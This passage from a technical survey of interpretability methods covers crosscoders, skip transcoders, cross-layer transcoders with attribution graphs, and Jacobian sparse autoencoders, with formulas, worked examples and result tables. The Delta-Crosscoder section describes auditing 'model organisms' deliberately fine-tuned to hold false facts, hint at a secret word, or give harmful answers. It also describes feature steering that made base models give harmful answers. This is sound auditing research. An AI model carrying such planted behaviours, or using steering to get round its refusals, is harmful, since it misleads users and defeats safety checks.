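### Narrow fine-tuning

The hardest case for a crosscoder is fine-tuning on one narrow subject, which changes the activations very little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, addressed it by training on the difference between the models as well as on their activations. If $a$ is an activation of the base model and $b$ the matching one of the fine-tuned model, the additional loss is

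$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (b - a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \big\rVert^2$$

where $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ hold the features' directions in the two models. The vector $z_\Delta$ contains only the activations of features that are not designated as shared, so shared features cannot account for the difference.

Suppose $a = (4, 1)$ and $b = (4, 1.2)$, and a shared feature reconstructs both as $(3.5, 1)$. The squared errors are 0.25 and 0.29. The change due to fine-tuning accounts for only 0.04 of the total of 0.54, so learning a feature for it would reduce the loss only slightly. In the difference $b - a = (0, 0.2)$, the shared parts cancel. The same 0.04 is now the entire additional loss, and a feature that writes $(0, 0.2)$ in the fine-tuned model removes it.

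The group made the differences larger by training partly on the models' own answers. They gave 100,000 general prompts to the base model and another 100,000 to the fine-tuned one, then ran both models on all the answers, which made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. They reserved 80% of the features for differences between the models and allowed fewer of these than of the shared features to be active at once.

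They tested the method on ten "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately fine-tune to have one odd behaviour. Two had learned false facts, one had to hint at a secret word without saying it, and one preferred cats after training on lists of numbers. The other six were trained on bad advice about money, health or sport and then gave harmful answers on other subjects too. For each model, they took the three non-shared features with the highest relative decoder norms and counted a success if at least one of them changed the behaviour as expected and fired on relevant texts.

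| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Designated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active features | 4 (5 by the paper's own list) |
| BatchTopK, 400 active features | 4 |

When the group compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, every relative decoder norm was between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce spurious differences. By default, the training data included the fine-tuning texts, which an auditor would often not have, but the group reports that leaving them out made no qualitative difference. An alternative method, in which an AI agent questions the model about its activations, did about equally well on most of the behaviours and better on the preference for cats.

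Kassem and colleagues also added the features' directions to the base models. The base model rejected one of the false facts, that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, but agreed with it once they added the direction. The same method made base models give harmful answers that they did not otherwise give. The cat feature was less specific and made the base model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

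A feature can thus be classed as exclusive to the fine-tuned model by its decoder length even though the base model's later layers already respond to its direction. Fine-tuning may then have taught the model to activate an existing direction in new situations rather than to form a new concept. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

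## Skip transcoders and the comparison with sparse autoencoders (2025)

While some groups built crosscoders for several layers or models, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose of the non-profit research group EleutherAI went back to imitating a single MLP layer. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, from January 2025, they added a linear map that runs straight from the layer's input to its output, and called the result a skip transcoder:

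$$f(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$W_{\text{skip}}$ is a matrix with one row and one column per dimension of the residual stream. For Pythia 160M, with 768 dimensions and 32,768 features, it holds about 590,000 of the transcoder's 51 million weights. Before training, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ are zero and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the average of the MLP's outputs, so the transcoder initially outputs that average for every input.

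### Why a linear map helps

If only 32 features are active on a token, a small change in the input can affect a plain transcoder's output only through those features' activations. An MLP has thousands of neurons, many of them active at once, so it responds to input changes in far more directions.

Suppose a layer adds half of its input, $0.5x$, to the residual stream, and also adds a specific vector when the input contains a Polish surname. To reproduce the $0.5x$ term, a plain transcoder needs two features per dimension, one for positive values and one for negative values. With 768 dimensions, that makes 1,536 features, about 768 of them active on every token. If only 32 features can be active at once, the transcoder will reproduce this term poorly, and the surname feature will have to compete with the copying features for one of the 32 places. A skip transcoder can set $W_{\text{skip}}$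 to half the identity matrix and use its features for the surnames.

Real layers are partly linear in this sense. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived the best linear approximation of an MLP from its weights, assuming that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. For a ReLU layer their result reduces to

$$W_{\text{lin}} = \sum_i p_i\, w^{\text{out}}_i \left(w^{\text{in}}_i\right)^\top$$

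where $p_i$ is the probability that neuron $i$ is active. This is the layer's Jacobian averaged over inputs. A neuron that is nearly always on is almost linear, so the map captures it well. For a neuron that is on half the time, the map uses half its weight on every input and is wrong by the other half each time. Belrose and Rigg applied the formula only to a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

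In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one MLP layer at a time in language models with a fitted linear map and measured the rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. In GPT-2 Medium, perplexity rose by 1.6 to 2.5% for layers 2 to 15, but the rise was 12.3% for the last layer and catastrophic for the first. In Pythia 2.8B, it rose by 1.9% for layer 10 and 513% for layer 0. Pythia 160M was harder to linearize, with rises of 8.6 to 118% across five layers. The small rises make the layers look more linear than they are, since even replacing the MLP's output with a constant raised perplexity by only 7 to 11% in the three layers that Dunefsky and colleagues measured.

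Paulo's group believe that the skip map keeps the features from redundantly reproducing the linear part. They did not test this by comparing $W_{\text{skip}}$ with a separately fitted linear map. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) proposes another way to address the limits of sparse layers, which is to give each unit its own linear map.

### Reconstruction

The group trained SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on Pythia 160M, and only SAEs and skip transcoders on the larger models. They used squared error as the only loss, allowed $k$ = 32, 64 or 128 active features, and trained on 8 billion tokens, over a hundred times as many as Dunefsky and colleagues had used. The table shows the percentage increase in next-token loss when each sparse model replaced an MLP layer.

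| Model | Features | $k$ | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

The plain transcoders did worse than the SAEs, as expected from their harder task, although they had matched or beaten SAEs in the 2024 comparison. Transcoders with the linear map did better than SAEs in every row.

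The size of the advantage is less certain. The plain transcoder did worse with 64 active features than with 32, which should not happen if training works well. The Gemma SAEs explained only 17 to 22% of the variance in the MLP outputs, against 67 to 82% for the skip transcoders. An SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, so such a poor fit suggests that something went wrong in training these SAEs, and the Gemma row probably exaggerates the gain. Also, $k$ counts only features, so at equal $k$ a skip transcoder has a dense component that the SAE lacks.

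### Scoring features with a language model

To measure interpretability, the group used an automatic procedure:

1. Collect texts on which a feature fires, and show 40 of them to Llama 3.1 70B with the active tokens highlighted. Four texts come from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak activations count too.
2. Ask the model for a description of the feature.
3. Give the description to a second copy of the model, together with 50 texts on which the feature fires and 50 on which it does not, and check its predictions.

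In detection, the second copy predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the feature fires on highlighted tokens. Guessing scores 50% on both. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and a perfect score is 1. SAE features had earlier scored much higher than neurons on similar tests. Each cell below lists the fuzzing and detection percentages, then the simulation score.

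| Model | $k$ | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 | 74.6 / 70.2 / 0.28 | 85.4 / 78.7 / 0.46 | 86.4 / 80.9 / 0.47 |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 71.8 / 67.2 / 0.30 | 83.7 / 77.5 / – | 86.9 / 81.1 / 0.42 |
| Pythia 410M | 32 | 78.4 / 72.7 / 0.35 | – | 89.5 / 83.8 / 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 / 71.7 / 0.34 | – | 85.7 / 79.4 / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 / 75.8 / 0.35 | – | 84.6 / 79.6 / 0.44 |

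Skip transcoders scored 4 to 15 points above SAEs on the first two tests. Plain transcoders came within 4 points of skip transcoders, so most of the gain does not come from the linear map. The descriptions of transcoder features also stayed more accurate on weak activations.

SAEs did about as well as skip transcoders on other measures. One of these, sparse probing, tests whether a classifier can recognise properties such as a text's sentiment or language from the features. On this test, skip transcoders scored higher on five of six layers of Pythia 160M, but SAEs scored higher on all three Gemma layers where both had scores, despite their poor reconstruction.

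### Human ratings and the choice of activations

Dunefsky and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they blindly rated 50 random features of each kind from layer 15 of Pythia 410M. They judged each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly.

| Rating | Transcoder features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

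A gap of three features in 50 could easily be due to chance. Among the interpretable features, 16 from the SAE but only 6 from the transcoder seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context.

Humans may judge differently from language models, but the two studies also used different SAEs. Paulo's group trained theirs on the MLP's output. For the human ratings, Dunefsky and colleagues used an SAE trained on the MLP's input, so that SAE and transcoder features would read from the same place. The input contains what all earlier layers have added, while the output contains only what one layer adds. Some or all of the 2025 advantage might therefore come from where a transcoder reads rather than from what it learns to predict. Of these comparisons, only the human ratings keep the reading location the same, and there are too few of them to rule out a moderate difference.

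The title's claim that transcoders "beat" SAEs thus applies to SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Paulo's group also suggested training transcoders instead of SAEs on the residual stream, but their main argument was that SAEs for neighbouring layers waste compute by learning the same features.

### What a high score leaves out

A feature can have a high interpretability score but matter little to the network. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, sorted one transcoder's features by fuzzing score, divided them into groups with equal total firing counts, and set one group at a time to zero. The loss rose by nearly the same amount for every group except two with very high scores.

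The tests can also be too easy. One feature, described as "the verb 'search' or its variants", had perfect scores but failed to fire on several uses of the word. The test did not detect this because it draws its negative examples at random, and random text rarely mentions searching.

Quirke and colleagues' main experiment concerned weak activations. In the small model SmolLM2-135M, one feature fired strongly on documentation inside Python code but weakly on all sorts of text. To remove such hidden meanings, the group forced every activation to be 0 or 1. The average score rose, but so did the language model's loss. Some features also now fired on more than half of all tokens for no recognisable reason, while no ordinary feature fired on more than 10%.

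A plain average over features hides this problem. Suppose 99 features each fire on one token in 10,000 and score 0.9, and one fires on every second token and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.90, but weighting each feature by how often it fires gives 0.51. With this weighting, the binary models often scored slightly worse than ordinary ones. They still scored higher in a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, but the group advised against using them for most purposes. The group suspects that some mixing of meanings is unavoidable, and that removing it in one place moves it elsewhere.

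Paulo's group reported only unweighted scores. Their transcoders had fewer very frequent features than their SAEs, so weighting the scores would not necessarily have closed the gap.

### Rewriting a layer in natural language

If a description captures a feature fully, someone who has only the description and the text should be able to predict the feature's activation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested this on a skip transcoder for the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. They replaced its encoder with Llama 3 8B, which read the description of each feature and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly it should fire on the last token of a text. With 32,768 features and 10,000 texts, this took 327 million predictions. The ratings were far too high, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled them to match the distribution of each feature's true activations, then passed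 the 32 largest for each text to the decoder.

The transcoder by itself raised Pythia's loss to that of a version trained on 25% of the data. Simulating all its features from descriptions raised the loss further, to that of a version trained on 10 to 15% of the data, which is about the loss from setting the layer's output to zero. An SAE on the residual stream gave a similar result, so the descriptions are not good enough for either kind of sparse model.

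The same kind of procedure gives scores of 80% or more in tests with as many positive texts as negative ones, but these descriptions failed because inactive features far outnumber active ones. In the transcoder, only 32 of 32,768 features fire on a token, or one in 1,024. Over 1,024,000 tokens, a feature would fire about 1,000 times. A description that was right 90% of the time, both when its feature fired and when it didn't, would correctly predict about 900 of those but also give about 102,000 false positives. Paulo and Belrose estimated that their descriptions correctly ruled out only about 80% of the cases in which a feature was off. Even 99% would leave more than 300 false positives per token. Llama 3 8B is a small model, and a stronger one might do better, but it would have to be extremely accurate to rule out so many inactive features.

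### A test against known neurons

None of these experiments shows whether a transcoder's features match the units the layer uses, because nobody knows what those units are in an ordinary network. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, therefore trained a five-layer language model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active on a token. The model's neurons are much easier to interpret than those of a dense model with the same loss.

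The group trained a transcoder and an SAE on the output of the middle MLP layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time. For every neuron, they found the feature that writes in the most similar direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Random directions would give about 0.24. The transcoder also had a higher average with 4 or 16 active features and with two other sparsity methods, in three runs each.

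This is the most direct evidence that predicting a layer's output recovers more of its mechanism than compressing that output does. But the layer is wide and sparse like a transcoder, unlike ordinary MLPs. Even in this layer, the typical feature pointed in a substantially different direction from the neuron it matched.

### The cost for circuit analysis

Between two features of plain transcoders, the direct connection is a single dot product. With skip transcoders, whatever feature $j$ writes also passes through the linear map of every layer on the way to feature $i$. Leaving out attention and normalization, the connection becomes

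$$V_{ij} = e_i^\top \left(I + W_{\text{skip}}^{(\ell'-1)}\right)\cdots\left(I + W_{\text{skip}}^{(\ell+1)}\right) d_j$$

where $\ell$ and $\ell'$ are the layers of features $j$ and $i$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is still a fixed number that researchers can calculate from the weights. But each layer offers two routes, through its map or around it, so ten layers in between give 1,024 paths.

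Suppose feature A writes $(1, 0)$ and a later feature C reads $(0, 1)$, so their dot product is zero. The skip map of a layer between them turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.5, 0.8)$. If A has activation 5, C now receives 5 × 0.8 = 4, even if no feature in the middle layer is active. A researcher can see that A promotes C, but no feature explains what the middle layer did. The map is dense, so it links almost every earlier feature to almost every later one and adds to the weight interference already present in transcoders.

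Paulo's group did not run circuit experiments, but they expected skip transcoders to give better circuits because their errors are smaller. They also pointed out that existing methods can already handle linear connections. Smaller errors leave less of a circuit unexplained. But a skip transcoder's features do not account for all the variance it explains, and the group did not report how much of it the features miss.

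## Cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model (2025)

With one plain or skip transcoder per layer, a researcher still has to trace a persistent feature through its copies in every layer. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen and colleagues avoided many of these copies with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the strictly causal crosscoder whose features write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP in a network with CLT features produces a replacement model, which researchers can examine instead of the original.

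### Architecture and training loss

A CLT has one group of features for each layer of the network. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream that layer $\ell$'s features read, and $y^\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. The activations and the reconstruction are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

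Each feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In a three-layer network, a feature in layer 1 has three decoder vectors, a feature in layer 2 has two and a feature in layer 3 has one. The reconstruction of layer 3's output is the sum of what the features in all three layers write there, so the features have to be trained together.

The training loss is

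$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\lVert d_i^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

where $d_i^\ell$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$ into one long vector, and the researcher chooses $\lambda$ and $c$. The function tanh rises almost in a straight line from zero and then levels off at 1. With $c = 1$ and a decoder of length 1, an activation of 0.5 adds 0.46 to the sum, an activation of 2 adds 0.96 and an activation of 10 adds 1.00. The penalty on a strong activation therefore barely depends on its size, so it causes much less shrinkage than L1. Combining tanh with JumpReLU gave slightly better results than the alternatives the group tried, though they suspect that other choices would work about as well.

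Unlike the sum of lengths in the crosscoders of Lindsey and colleagues, this penalty adds about $\lambda$ for a strongly active feature, however many layers it writes to. Sixteen strongly active single-layer features add about $16\lambda$, so training favours merging features across layers.

The group trained CLTs of several sizes on two models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The research model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLTs have 17 groups of features.

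| Model | Total features | Training tokens, largest CLT | Active features per token, largest CLT | Normalized reconstruction error, largest CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 300,000 to 10 million | about 3 billion | 88 | about 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 300,000 to 30 million | about 16 billion | 235 | 21.7% |

### How a CLT shortens a chain

Networks often write the same information several times. In many models, residual stream vectors grow longer from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner saw this growth in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families and conjectured that it makes room for new information. Ameisen and colleagues also found it in their 18-layer model. Layer normalization divides the stream by its size, so anything written early becomes fainter as later layers write at a larger scale. Later layers have to amplify an early concept to keep it readable.

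Suppose a token's embedding contains a concept with strength 1 along a direction $u$, and each of the next three MLP layers doubles that strength. The layers add $u$, $2u$ and $4u$, so a feature in layer 4 that reads $u$ receives an input of 8. Per-layer transcoders need a feature in each of the three layers, with activations 1, 2 and 4. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature in layer 1 with activation 1 and decoder vectors $u$, $2u$ and $4u$ for layers 1, 2 and 3.

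| | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Features between the token and T | 3 | 1 |
| Input to T | 1 (token) + 1 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 1 (token) + 7 = 8 |
| Connections to examine | 10 | 3 |
| Paths from the token to T | 8 | 2 |
| Average path length | 2.5 steps | 1.9 steps |

The average gives more weight to stronger paths. Each input to a node counts as a share of that node's total input, and a path's strength is the product of the shares along it.

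The single feature's decoder vectors are fixed, so it reproduces the amplification exactly only if the later layers amplify the concept by the same factor on every text. If layer 3 amplified the concept only in some contexts, the CLT would need another feature to represent the difference.

The clearest real example of a CLT shortening paths is the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". The graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the CLT reduced all of them to features in layer 1. On one prompt of this kind, the average path length was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT, each with 10 million features in total. Across a set of ordinary texts, short paths also carried more of the influence in CLT graphs than in per-layer transcoder graphs.

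Shorter graphs can also leave out part of the model's actual computation. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other in later layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. If it also happens in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful there.

### Building a local replacement model

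The replacement model keeps the original model's attention layers but replaces each MLP's output with the CLT's. At each layer, the CLT computes features from the residual stream and adds up what these features and those from earlier layers write to that layer. The CLT was trained on the original model's activations, but here its input already contains its own earlier errors, so the errors can grow from layer to layer. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in only half of the test cases.

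For a close study of one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization denominators and every MLP's input and output.
2. Compute the CLT's features and reconstructions from the recorded inputs.
3. For each token and layer, subtract the reconstruction from the MLP's true output. The difference is an error vector.
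4. Run the model again with the CLT in place of the MLPs, keep the recorded attention patterns and denominators fixed, and add each error vector where it belongs.

The second run matches the first exactly. The embeddings are the same, so the first layer's features have the same activations as in step 2. Their output plus the error vector equals the true MLP output, so the next layer also receives the true residual stream. The same holds for every later layer.

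Holding these parts fixed also makes each feature's input a sum. An attention head with fixed attention weights is linear, as is division by a fixed denominator. Each CLT feature adds its activation times a fixed vector, and the error vectors are constants. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's JumpReLU threshold, above which the activation equals the sum of the feature's inputs.

The contribution of an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$, which may be at another token, is

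$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^\top\, J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, d_s^{\,\ell}, \qquad a_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what $s$ writes at layer $\ell$ per unit of activation, and $e_t$ is the direction $t$ reads. $J_{\ell\to\ell_t}$ is the Jacobian from the residual stream at $s$'s token, after layer $\ell$, to the stream at $t$'s token, with the MLP outputs, attention patterns and denominators held constant. It equals a sum over all paths through the stream and the attention heads. A step along the stream leaves the vector unchanged, and a step through a head multiplies it by the attention weight and $W_O W_V$. An embedding or error vector $v$ contributes $e_t^\top J v$. The second sum runs over every earlier feature, embedding and error vector.

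In the earlier example, suppose T is at the next token and a head copies $u$ to it with an attention weight of 0.5. The CLT predicts outputs of $1u$, $2u$ and $4u$, but the real layers output $1u$, $2.3u$ and $3.9u$.

| Source | Strength along $u$ | Contribution to T |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 1 | 0.5 |
| CLT feature, all three layers | 7 | 3.5 |
| Error in layer 2 | +0.3 | +0.15 |
| Error in layer 3 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
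| Total | 8.2 | 4.1 |

T's activation is 4.1, exactly as in the original stream, and the table accounts for all of it.

These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error vectors and the most likely next tokens. For each node that receives input, one backward pass through the model gives the contributions of all earlier nodes, so computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limited this step to the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs were hard to fit in memory. Researchers prune the graph before reading it.

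### What the exact match guarantees

The local replacement model gives the same activations and outputs as the original model on the prompt it was built for, no matter how good the CLT is. Even a CLT with no features would match, because the error vectors would then equal the full MLP outputs. The match is therefore not evidence that the CLT computes those outputs the same way the model does.

The recorded attention patterns, denominators and errors apply only to the prompt they came from. Even on that prompt, if a researcher changes one feature, the local replacement model keeps the old errors and denominators, while the corresponding quantities in the original model would change. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and may diverge further away. When they perturbed both models, the divergence grew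 considerably over several layers.

The construction guarantees that the contributions to each active feature sum exactly to its total input. But the original MLPs were nonlinear, and the group asks what happened to that nonlinearity. Some of it became multi-step paths, which a researcher can follow. Some is in the frozen attention patterns and denominators, which the method doesn't explain. The CLT may also have replaced some of it with a linear shortcut that usually gives the right result but isn't what the model does.

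An analysis of one prompt can also give a narrow picture of a feature. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire researchers trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and built a graph for the greater-than prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They then tested the graph's most influential features on about 100 other starting years. The feature with the strongest connection to the answer "18" promoted later years more than earlier ones, but largely regardless of the starting year, so it could promote "62" even when the starting year was 1790. Another feature affected the answer only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, and promoted continuations between about 10 and 30. Hanna and colleagues had found neurons whose effects follow the starting year much more closely. The CLT found features relevant to the task, but Goodfire suspects it may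 break the computation down differently from the neurons.

### Error nodes and graph scores

An error vector appears in the graph as a node without inputs, so any path traced back to it ends there. Two scores measure how much this affects a graph. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of nodes' direct inputs that comes from features or tokens, with more weight for nodes that affect the output more.

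In the three-layer chain with per-layer transcoders and T as the output, the $2u$ that layer 2 writes becomes an error if that layer's transcoder lacks its feature. T receives a quarter of its input directly from that error and half from the layer-3 feature, which gets half of its own input from the error. The replacement score is therefore 0.5, while the completeness score is about 0.71 because it also counts the links that are still intact. A CLT avoids such gaps if it has the one feature that spans the chain, but without that feature all three outputs become errors.

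On one prompt from patent text, a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders with 10 million features each had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78. Their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37, so far more of the CLT graph's paths had no gaps. Averaged over the test texts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change of method. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Those figures come from other models and prompts, so they don't show that the newer CLTs are better.

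### Per-layer transcoders and neurons as alternatives

CLTs have an advantage in comparisons at an equal number of features because each of their features has more parameters, with about nine decoder vectors on average in the 18-layer model instead of one. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also compared the two designs at equal training compute. CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others. They need far fewer features to reach a given performance, which makes up for the extra compute each feature requires. The case for CLTs at equal compute is thus weaker than the scores at equal size suggest, and is based largely on their shorter graphs.

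The group says that per-layer transcoders, or even the MLP's own neurons, can replace the CLT in the rest of the procedure and still give useful results. For neurons, they set every activation below a threshold to zero, because strong activations are easier to interpret than weak ones. At a threshold that made the neurons about as interpretable as features, this damaged the model's behaviour much more than either kind of transcoder did. But neurons require no training, so they can be a convenient place to start.

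Other researchers have used the procedure with per-layer transcoders, which reduces the sum over layers in the contribution formula to a single term, $A_{s\to t} = a_s\, e_t^\top J\, d_s$. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses this version, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3 4B, which processes images as well as text. The open software package *circuit-tracer* builds graphs from either kind of transcoder.

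### Limitations of the method

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can't explain why a head attended to a particular token, and for some prompts this is the main question. If a text mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku traces this answer to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model found that token by searching for what had followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show why the model chose 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found that freezing the attention patterns also determined the answer. They also found three features that seemed to mark the correct option, and activating these on option C made the model answer "C". They had to find this by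 hand, outside the graph.

Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. When the group gave the model a malware request written in scrambled letters, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the group could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Such text is unlike most of the CLT's training data, so this failure is most likely on the unusual inputs that safety researchers often want to understand.

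The graphs also show only active features by default, even though a feature can matter because it was suppressed. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan leaves them out. The group found the suppressed features by comparing that question with a similar one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but this works only if the researcher already has an idea of what to compare.

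Larger CLTs can split a concept too finely. The group wrote twelve prompts that Haiku continues with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. One feature in the smallest CLT was active on six, while almost half of the "during" features in the largest were active on only one. Researchers therefore group similar features by hand, which takes time and probably loses information. Even after pruning, a graph for a short prompt typically has hundreds of features and thousands of connections. Most features receive many small inputs instead of a few large ones.

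Like a single-layer transcoder, a CLT may reconstruct accurately through a different computation from the model's. The group hopes that training on varied text, and on every layer's output as well as the final one, makes this less likely. But the loss rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity, so they treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. These tests are coarser than the graph, which gives a separate prediction for every pair of features. The group usually changed several features at once and reported the layer where the change had the greatest effect.

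## Sparse connections and sparse linear maps (2025–2026)

Transcoders limit how many features are active on a token, but not how many connections each feature has. In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, most features receive many small inputs, which makes a circuit hard to read even when each feature has a clear meaning. Two projects from 2025 therefore also trained for sparse connections. Other researchers kept only a few units active but made each unit a linear map instead of a single direction, because some computations need very many directions to describe.

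### Two autoencoders around the real MLP

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, compared a circuit to a computer program. A function with five arguments is readable, but one with 32,000 is nearly impossible to reason about, even if each argument makes sense. Their method leaves the MLP in place and puts a TopK SAE on each side of it, one for the layer's input $x$ and one for its output $y$. The layer then becomes a function from input features to output features:

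$$f_s = \text{encode}_y \circ \text{MLP} \circ \text{decode}_x \circ \text{TopK}$$

From right to left, this keeps the $k$ largest input features, decodes them into a vector, runs the real MLP on that vector and encodes the result as output features. The entry $J_{ij}$ of its Jacobian is the slope of output feature $i$ in input feature $j$. The training loss adds a penalty on these slopes to the reconstruction errors of the two SAEs:

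$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_i \sum_j |J_{ij}|$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this trains two ordinary SAEs. With a larger $\lambda$, training looks for features that connect sparsely. Suppose two input features and two output features are active, and every input affects every output:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

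The absolute values add up to 2. If the input SAE rotates its two directions by 45 degrees, each input feature affects only one output feature, with a slope of 0.71, and the sum falls to 1.41. If the new directions reconstruct the activations equally well, the loss is lower with them, even though the MLP has not changed.

The full Jacobian is far too large to compute. With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, it has about a trillion entries. But only $k$ output features are active on a token, and a small change in the input leaves the others at zero. The TopK step at the start of $f_s$ does the same for the inputs, because a slight increase in an inactive feature does not bring it into the top $k$. All the other entries are therefore exactly zero. For $k = 32$, this leaves at most 1,024 entries per token, about a millionth of the total. For an ordinary, ungated MLP, Farnik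 and colleagues also derived these entries by hand:

$$J_{\text{active}} = \left(W^{\text{enc}}_{y,\,\text{active}}\, W_{\text{out}}\right) \sigma'(z) \left(W_{\text{in}}\, W^{\text{dec}}_{x,\,\text{active}}\right)$$

Here $z$ holds the inputs to the neurons, and $\sigma'(z)$ is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes. The first bracket has $k$ rows, one per active output feature, and the second has $k$ columns, one per active input feature. The formula takes three matrix multiplications instead of $k$ backward passes. On Pythia 70M, training a pair of SAEs with the Jacobian term took 72 minutes, about a tenth longer than training two ordinary SAEs at 33 minutes each.

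### How sparse the connections become

Farnik and colleagues trained pairs on three Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, with 32 active features on each side. Slopes between active features are almost never exactly zero, so the group counted those above small thresholds such as 0.01. The penalty greatly reduced this count. The largest slopes stayed about the same size while the total fell, so the penalty mostly made the Jacobian sparser rather than shrinking all the slopes equally.

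With $\lambda$ at about 0.5 for Pythia 410M, the language model's loss was only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs, and the features had similar interpretability scores. At larger values, reconstruction deteriorated almost entirely in the output SAE, for reasons the group could not explain. The strongest connections were generally interpretable, although some were not very informative. For example, one connection linked two features that both fired on the token just before "'t" in words like "didn't", so it shows only that the layer passes this property on.

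Repeating the experiment on a network with random weights is a better test of whether the sparse connections reflect something the network has learned. Heap and colleagues had earlier found that ordinary SAEs get roughly equal interpretability scores on random and trained transformers. The Jacobians, however, were sparser in the trained network, with or without the penalty, and the penalty improved sparsity much more there. Farnik and colleagues described the finding as preliminary, but it suggests that the method finds structure learned in training.

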